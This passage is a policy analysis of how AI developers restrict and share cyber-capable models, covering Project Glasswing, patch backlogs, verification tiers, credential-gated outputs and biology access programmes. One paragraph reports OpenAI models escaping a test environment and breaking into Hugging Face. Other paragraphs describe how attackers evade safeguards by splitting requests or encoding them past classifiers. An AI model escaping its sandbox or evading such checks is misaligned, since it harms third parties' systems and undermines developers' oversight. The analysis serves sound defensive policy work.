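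*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence on giving keystone defenders access first. It compares large US firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that could not use it. Relative to the other firms, the US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, although the number exploited did not change. Mosk could not see whether customers installed the patches, and Anthropic had not chosen the firms at random. The results are encouraging about giving a few defenders early access, but they don't show how many more a developer should admit.

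### The cost of admitting more users

The risk of a leak could grow with the number of user organisations. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking access, for example through a stolen password, and that these chances are independent. The chance that none of n organisations leaks is 0.999^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^n.

To compare this with the benefits, suppose also that the 50 most important organisations each protect 10 million people, the next 150 protect 100,000 each, and the next 800 protect 1,000 each, with no overlap. All of these numbers are invented.

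| Users admitted | Chance of at least one leak | People protected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 500 million |
| 200 | 18.1% | 515 million |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 515.8 million |

Expanding access from 50 users to 200 adds about 13 percentage points to the risk of a leak and protects 3% more people, while expanding it from 200 to 1,000 adds another 45 points and protects less than 0.2% more. If the gatekeeper began with the 800 smallest organisations, it would accept a 55% chance of a leak to protect only 800,000 people. When all users are equally likely to leak, the gatekeeper should start with those whose work protects the most people.

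The number of people an organisation protects is only a rough guide to how much giving it access adds to defence. Two companies searching the same software library may find the same flaws, while a small firm that examines neglected pump controllers may find flaws nobody else would. The harm from a leak is smaller if the developer quickly notices and closes the account, and it shrinks over time as defenders repair flaws and attackers get similar tools elsewhere. A gatekeeper that starts with 50 users should therefore admit more later.

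The 0.1% figure could be far too high or too low. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* used three real secrets that became public to estimate each involved person's yearly chance of exposing the secret. The estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million. If these rates applied to AI access, an organisation with 50 people using the model would have about a 0.02% to 1.2% chance of a leak each year. This range is only a rough indication, because keeping a secret is different from protecting an account. The risk also grows over time. If each user's yearly chance of causing a leak is 0.1%, the risk for 50 users rises from 4.9% in one year to 13.9% over three.

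The assumption of independence fails when users share a weakness. If many of them rely on the same login provider, one break-in could expose them all. If each user's chance of a leak is still 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula suggests, because leaks happen together, but the resulting leak is larger. Each user's chance may also depend on how many others there are. The gatekeeper may have less time to vet each applicant when the list is long, while attackers know exactly whom to target when it is short.

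Access can leak through the developer and its contractors as well as through users. Members of an online chat group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). If the developer and its contractors had a 5% chance of leaking access, the total risk with 50 users would be 9.6%, and the 5% would remain even if the gatekeeper admitted nobody. Scheme D would also carry this risk, however few people ran the model.

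## Project Glasswing: one company's chosen partners for Claude Mythos

Project Glasswing is a real case of a gatekeeper that started with about 50 users and grew to about 200. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar.

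In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Claude Mythos. It also expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon. Anthropic never expected to keep the capability from attackers for good, so the project should be judged as a head start for defenders.

### How large the jump in capability was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write code that exploits it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, considers the two skills separately.

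The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equal based partly on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly on tests too easy to separate the two. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

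It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Epoch AI tracked 21 notable organisations, which recorded 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain is probably fewer false alarms and more accurate judgements of which flaws are serious.

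Later data cast some doubt on the judgement of severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The main argument for restricting Mythos Preview is therefore its skill at building exploits. Defenders outside Glasswing may have lost less than the publicity suggested, because public models could already find many flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using a model that anyone could buy.

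### Partners and terms

Anthropic lists 12 launch partners for Project Glasswing, including itself. The other 11 are three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, bringing the total to roughly 50. The expansion in June raised it to about 200.

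Launch partners use the model for defensive security work, through Anthropic's own interface or cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The price is $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover this use, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It also promised to share what it learned with the industry, but its project page lists no deadline for partners to fix the flaws they find.

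The organisations that joined in June are based in more than 15 countries, and most provide critical infrastructure to other countries too. They include power and water organisations, which had been largely absent, and healthcare, communications and hardware organisations. Many are vendors whose code other organisations depend on, so a single repair can protect many customers. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached 0.1% of them. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged the project with its application-based programme in October.

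Anthropic published the general grounds for its choices. One was the harm that an attack on an organisation's code could do. It also named essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers as priorities for later rounds. It did not publish how it estimated the number of people an attack would affect, how it ranked organisations that met its criteria, or which ones it turned down. The figure of 100 million people applied to most of the June partners, so it cannot have been a strict minimum. The announcement does not describe the security requirements that new partners had to meet.

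Without this information, an organisation that Anthropic passed over cannot tell whether it ranked too low or was never considered. Outsiders also cannot rule out commercial motives, since three of the launch partners sell access to Anthropic's models. But IAPS named Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as keystone defenders in 2025, before the project existed, and they would be near the top of any sensible ranking by how many people depend on a company's software.

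Tighter requirements for partners would probably not have stopped the online chat group that reportedly got in with the help of a contractor's employee.

### From discovery to installation

There are two sets of figures on the flaws Mythos Preview has found, each for different software. The first covers the partners' own code. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

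Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000 flaws or tell how many the partners have fixed. Some of this secrecy is justified because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. By convention, finders publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. However, *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public record.

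That record, the second set of figures, covers flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code to check that the company has not altered them.

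A flaw in the open-source scan passes through several stages before anyone is safer:

1. A Claude model finds a possible flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces it, rates its severity and writes a report. Anthropic skips this check for some flaws, including when maintainers ask for unchecked findings.
3. The software's maintainers receive the report in private.
4. The maintainers write and release a patch.
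5. Organisations that use the software install the patch, often after a vendor has built it into a product.

The table gives the dashboard's totals, from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
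| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No figure |

Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 had gone through outside review and 3,225 straight to the maintainers, so some may be false alarms. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the total. Anthropic prioritises the more serious flaws, so the rate may be lower among the rest. The confirmed flaws also include some that had already been reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

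The last row of the table matters most to a hospital or a water utility. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed, and the dashboard does not measure installation. A published patch can also temporarily increase the danger. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published patches into working attacks before users received the update.

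### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security company VulnCheck's own count of the ledger's entries. Garrity works at VulnCheck. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276 entries, 217 (about 4%) were marked fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but were not yet marked fixed, and 193 were still waiting for Anthropic to report them.

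The dashboard shows 629 patches, or about 12% of reported flaws. Anthropic does not explain why this differs from the ledger's figure. One possibility is that details of a patched flaw stay out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends, while the patch appears on the dashboard at once. The gap already existed in September, when Garrity found 421 patches on the dashboard and only 202 in the ledger.

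The trend also depends on the source. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results damning, partly because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over about the same period. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has an interest in how people read these numbers.

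Both shares also understate how many reported flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports are recent. The ledger showed about 2,300 reported flaws in early September and about 5,100 by November, including those already fixed. More than half of the reports were therefore less than two months old, and maintainers still had time to fix those flaws under the 90-day convention. If all 629 patches were for flaws reported by early September, maintainers had fixed about 27% of those older reports, which is much higher than 4% but still leaves most of them open.

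Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Across all severities, the totals for that day, preserved by Openwall, were 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Maintainers had therefore patched only 22 of the 1,066 less severe flaws, or 2%. The overall share of flaws patched can thus understate the reduction in risk.

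VulnCheck also argues that attackers show little interest in the flaws Anthropic finds. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers using only two of them. This is weak evidence against the project. It could mean that the flaws were never worth attacking, or that defenders repaired them before attackers could use them, which is what Glasswing was meant to achieve.

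### Why repair is slow

Some of the delay occurs before maintainers hear about a flaw. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000, a gap that its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes to a shortage of people to check them. The company also holds many confirmed flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. Meanwhile, other people find some of them. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived. The unreported flaws would also be valuable to a thief, which gives Anthropic another reason to report them quickly.

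The new service, OSS Scanner, scans projects for free on request and leaves their maintainers to check the results. This shortens Anthropic's queue but may give maintainers more work. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws because many duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

The maintainers of curl, a code library for transferring data, have described this burden in public. In May, after hours of checking, they reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview to one low-severity flaw. Anthropic later sent 45 more reports, of which curl had published 34 by early November. Its maintainers had rejected 19 of those as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and had nine still to assess. Since late October the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so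 many were arriving from all sources, according to Cornelißen. Curl is one of the most heavily checked libraries in the world, so reports to other projects are probably more useful on average.

According to Anthropic's May update, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. That is close to what a well-staffed company might hope for, so the wait seems to come mainly from the queue. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month both from May to early September and from then until November, while new reports rose from roughly 200 a month to about 1,400. Patches normally come some weeks after reports, so the patching rate may still rise, but so far more reports have not led to more patches.

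Organisations that own the code they scan can fix flaws faster. The businesses that patched 2,100 flaws with Claude Security in three weeks were fixing their own software, whereas open-source maintainers are often volunteers. The businesses patched flaws at about 30 times the rate of the open-source scan, although the two groups had different software and flaws. Glasswing's large partners also own their code. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Mosk's comparison of companies with and without early access found a similar effect on disclosures. The restricted model therefore benefits customers of big software companies sooner than people who depend on a small open-source project.

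Fewer, better-checked reports might help maintainers. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanner that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, checking each one and attaching proof before contacting anyone. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them, though these projects may have been easier to deal with. Careful checking also limits how much one team can report. The 96 repairs equal about a month of repairs from Anthropic's scan, which has produced reports for 680 projects.

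Another answer is to have AI write the patches, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two other models from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six flaws. Both had a low rate of complete repairs. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The flaws were unusually hard and newer models may do better, but at that time a skilled engineer who knew the software still had to check each patch.

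### What six or seven months allow

In October, Lee and Barry (2026) measured for Epoch AI how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skill (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag is a different measure from Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend, despite the similar numbers.

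For Mythos Preview, the defender's window lasted between four and seven months. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported the launch of GLM-5.3 on 17 August, just over four months after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models comparable. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind, because Mythos Preview was only about four months old. In November Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) bases that comparison on three simulated networks, and Mythos 5 is the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The window had therefore closed by November, whether or not GLM-5.3 was comparable. In June Anthropic had expected it to stay open for another 6 to 12 months.

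The usual timetable for handling flaws takes up much of such a window. If a maintainer needs the full 90 days to write a patch and users then have 45 days to install it, 135 days pass between report and publication. Anthropic would therefore have to report a flaw within the first 48 days of a six-month window, which lasts about 183 days, or within the first 78 days of a seven-month window. By 22 May, day 45 of Glasswing, it had reported 1,596 flaws, about 31% of the November total. With a six-month window, roughly two thirds of the reports came too late for a maintainer and users who needed all the time the timetable allows.

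Many maintainers work faster than that, so the actual rate of repair is a better guide. Between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 164 days, the dashboard's count of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and its count of patches by 532. If both continued at the same average rate for six and a half months, the totals would be:

| | Per month | Over 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | about 650 | about 4,200 |
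| Flaws patched | about 100 | about 640 |
| Added to the backlog | about 550 | about 3,560 |

Maintainers would have to work between six and seven times as fast to keep up. At the current rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports open in November. Some are false alarms, but even if half of the unchecked ones were, clearing the rest would take more than two years. Attackers with an open-weight model would not find every remaining flaw, and many would not be worth exploiting. But the duplicates and the 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched show that separate searches often find the same flaws.

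Doubling the monthly rate of repair would fix as many flaws as doubling the length of the window. Anthropic has little control over the window, which depends on how quickly other developers catch up, but it can pay for more repairs. Giving more organisations access to the model would help where they own the code and employ people to fix it. Having more people search the same volunteer-run projects for flaws would mostly add to the queue of repairs.

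Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It wrote in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches, and it has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps open-source maintainers handle reports. The $4 million in donations committed at the launch was small for this purpose. It would come to about $5,900 each if divided equally among the 680 open-source projects that had received reports by November.

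## Verification programmes for security professionals

Project Glasswing left out most security professionals because Anthropic chose its members. Those without an invitation can apply to a trusted access programme, in which an AI company relaxes some safeguards for users it has verified.

OpenAI published an example of how verified access changes a model's responses. A flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool for checking whether a server was out of date. With verified access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

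### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify themselves by sending a photo of a government identity document to Persona, a verification company, according to Willison's *14th April 2026* (2026). In April OpenAI added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Users had to apply separately for this model, which OpenAI at first gave only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also announced the aim of expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

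In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the filters that screen security requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI needed the special models because a general model is itself trained to refuse, and still refuses when the filters around it are removed. The company tested this with its own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers with access to it had complained of persistent refusals.

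Blue therefore offered almost no benefit for the most aggressive work. OpenAI designed it for other tasks, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and did not publish a similar figure for those.

GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical on the company's own risk scale, above the High rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests it turned 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Even organisations in the Red tier need separate approval to use it, and OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

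### One model, two products

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block or limit work in areas such as hacking and biology. Vetted users can get Mythos, the restricted version, which Kovacs (2026) reported on in November in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the safeguards against hacking, so the biology safeguards still apply to verified security testers.

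The table gives the results that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists for tests with a Mythos score.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Cybersecurity scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | Not given | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% |

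The public version scored 0.7 percentage points lower on the science test, the only test with scores for both versions. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Anthropic gives no cybersecurity score for Fable 5.2, so the comparison most relevant to this programme is missing. The model would probably score low on tasks resembling an attack, since Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work.

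Other comparisons in the same results can mislead. Mythos 5.2 scored 14.6 points higher than Mythos 5.1 on the cybersecurity scenarios because it is a better model, not because its safeguards are looser. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% under the same heading, but each company's models faced different tasks.

Because Anthropic uses one model for both Fable and Mythos, it can unlock a capability by changing an account's settings instead of training another model. But anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards gains access to Mythos's abilities. Getting around the safeguards on OpenAI's public models gives somewhat less capability. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

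### Applying to Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's programme began in April 2026 with a single level of access and covered only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October the company merged it with Project Glasswing and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table shows Anthropic's account of the rules in early December. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

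| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | 25 | None |

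Applicants first prove their identity. Individuals need government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies on everyone's behalf.

The applicant then describes the work. A description is enough for Defense Access, but Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a year-old scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The team must also prove its testers' skill and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

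Anthropic also sets account security rules, which are stricter in higher tiers. Defense users must log in with a second proof of identity and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December they will need a login method that resists phishing, and long-lived keys will stop working. Red Team users also need background checks and devices that their organisation controls. Applicants attest to these measures themselves, whereas US inspectors visit a pathogen laboratory before it receives its certificate.

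After a business account is approved, an administrator usually has to assign the extra capabilities to particular people or projects. If a Red Team or Specialized customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its projects lose access until it removes someone. Approval is also narrow. In September, under the older rules, Anthropic told the firm Fintable that it would stop blocking basic penetration testing by default, but only for one named account, according to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026).

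Anthropic forbids some acts in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bars any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. The filters may still block approved users' permitted work by mistake.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Verified users accept closer surveillance in return for looser filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos and the model's answers for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and staff can review the flags. Organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt for work on their own systems.

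Data retention is hard to accept for security firms that handle clients' secrets, as IAPS foresaw. Anthropic is developing an arrangement in which customers store the data in their own cloud systems and automated monitoring runs on it there. This arrangement was not yet generally available in early December. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include an exemption from data retention. A customer that already has an exemption must set up a separate form of safety processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

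Users also worry about how else a company might use the data. In the autumn OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if members had chosen not to share those sessions. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their methods and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still refuse to let OpenAI train on their data, and that the company would use it only to prevent abuse.

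Monitoring is also meant to catch damage that a model does without being asked. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Vetting customers does not reduce this risk. OpenAI therefore used a simulation of the incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the systems its user names, and added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself.

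Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. By contrast, OpenAI support told one customer that they could neither retry nor appeal.

### Matching credentials to each answer

Both programmes attach permissions to an account or project. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking a user's credentials whenever the model's answer enters a dangerous subject. Wybitul has not built or tested this design.

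The design responds to attackers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. Instead of asking how to make a virus evade the immune system, an attacker might ask which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise, a question a biology student might also ask. A developer can delete the knowledge from the model, but that also withholds it from legitimate users such as the student. Training the model to refuse, or filtering its answers, allows case-by-case decisions, but the only evidence about the user is what the user chooses to write.

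Wybitul proposes that the developer define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publish the credentials each one requires. A classifier would sort the model's output into these categories as the model writes. In the simplest version, everyday content requires no credentials, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity require the user to have a confirmed link to an institution. Outside companies that already verify identities would check the credentials.

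If an answer clearly falls into a high-risk category and the user lacks the credential, the system stops and explains what is missing. If the classification is uncertain, the model continues, but the system keeps detailed records for later review. Verified users get their answer, and the system keeps a record in case of an audit. The system refuses plainly harmful requests from all users, including verified ones.

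Credentials can help distinguish defenders from attackers who make the same request. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask for the same exploit, 990 of them defenders and 10 attackers. A filter based only on the request must serve all of them or none. A credential check that passes 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers would serve 891 defenders and one attacker. That is a large improvement, but the check would also turn away 99 defenders to stop nine attackers.

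A classifier that runs separately from the model has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it watches. An attacker may then be able to use a code that the model understands and the classifier does not. Wybitul's answer is to build the classifier into the model as a set of small gated modules:

1. During training, examples from a risk category change only one small module, a technique called gradient routing. The specialist knowledge should then collect in that module.
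2. A gate learns to switch the module on whenever an answer needs that knowledge.
3. A mechanism outside the model watches the gate. When it opens, the mechanism checks the user's credentials and stops the answer if they are missing.

The model would have to open the gate to answer well, so disguising the question should not help an attacker. Gradient routing has shown promise in smaller models, but nobody has shown that it works in large models with gates of this kind. Developers would also need to choose the categories before training and keep both false alarms and missed answers rare.

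Wybitul also leaves open which credentials to require and how to protect users' privacy, and concedes that the system could create unequal access. Requiring a link to an institution would shut out a skilled researcher who works alone. Like the FBI's records check, this requirement would not have stopped an insider such as Bruce Ivins.

### Wide and narrow admission

OpenAI argues for wide admission on the grounds that defenders are too numerous and varied for a company to pick them well. In April it proposed clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it would automate over time. It did not consider it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic had just restricted Mythos Preview to organisations it invited. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) presented the two approaches as different responses to similar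 risks.

By December the two companies' programmes had become more similar, though access for individuals had widened at Anthropic and narrowed at OpenAI. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access. In August OpenAI said both Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red, were available to approved individuals. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception. Blue does not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest general model, so individuals verified only for Blue use Astra on the same terms as the public.

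OpenAI's criteria have also become less objective than its April argument implied. It now considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judgement and may favour well-known applicants. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence for Red Team Access is more specific, so applicants can estimate their chances before applying, although providing that evidence does not guarantee approval.

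OpenAI's change is consistent with its original caveat that models trained to be more permissive need tighter controls. An identity document makes a user traceable, which deters casual misuse, but it is weak evidence that the user is honest. An identity check may be enough for a model slightly better than the free alternatives, but it is a poor basis for giving someone access to a model that can turn hundreds of Linux flaws into exploits.

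Either approach gives the companies unusual influence over a profession they do not belong to. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described them as a new power centre that helps decide which defenders get the best tools.

### Independent researchers, small firms and foreign applicants

There is good evidence that safeguards obstructed legitimate work, but much less evidence about who applied for verification and failed to get it. Helton, a security practitioner, described running into Anthropic's new restrictions in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme rules include the number of applicants admitted or refused, so outsiders cannot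 calculate an acceptance rate for any group.

Independent researchers can join both programmes quickly, but only at the lowest tier. Anthropic's Defense Access tier lets them confirm that a flaw is real, but writing exploits requires the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. A researcher working alone may therefore lack help writing the exploit that would prove how serious a flaw is. Maintainers who already receive too many weak reports have reason to want that proof.

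A small testing firm can reach Anthropic's Red Team tier without a well-known accreditation if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with recognised certificates, and can show recent work for a client. A one-person consultancy cannot meet the staffing condition, but it can still qualify if the public catalogue of software flaws has recently credited it with a discovery. Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Approval covers only a firm's own systems, so a firm that tests clients' systems must then apply again, which takes about another week.

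That second approval lets a firm's own staff run the model for clients, who receive a finished report or repaired code. OpenAI has a similar partner programme. A hospital with no security researchers can benefit from such services if it can pay. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* that OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits in September for defenders who cannot afford Daybreak itself. Infrastructure operators, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers can apply, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees neither credits nor access to a model.

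A company outside the United States could meet every security requirement and still be refused because of the country it works in, and better evidence may not change that. In its October rules, Anthropic listed an organisation's legal environment as a possible reason for refusal, along with the risks that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic also takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

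The US government has a role in granting Specialized Access, the top tier, so a European firm that tests its own country's power grid depends partly on American officials for access. Glasswing members, who come from more than 15 countries, moved into this tier without a new review for current models, so the burden of review falls on new applicants. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad, but it has set no target for how long reviews should take.

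## Biological AI for vetted scientists, and results shared with everyone

Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its models' biology safeguards in place, so vaccine researchers and security testers need different permissions. Anthropic and OpenAI both opened programmes for life scientists in 2026. Applicants go through checks similar to those for cyber programmes, but restricting a model achieves something different in biology than in cybersecurity.

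Everyone who uses a software library can install the same repair, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Researchers have to design and test a vaccine, manufacturers have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. The first COVID-19 vaccines broke records for speed and still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome. A company can often restore its computers from backups after an attack, but nobody can recall a contagious virus after its release or reverse the deaths it causes.

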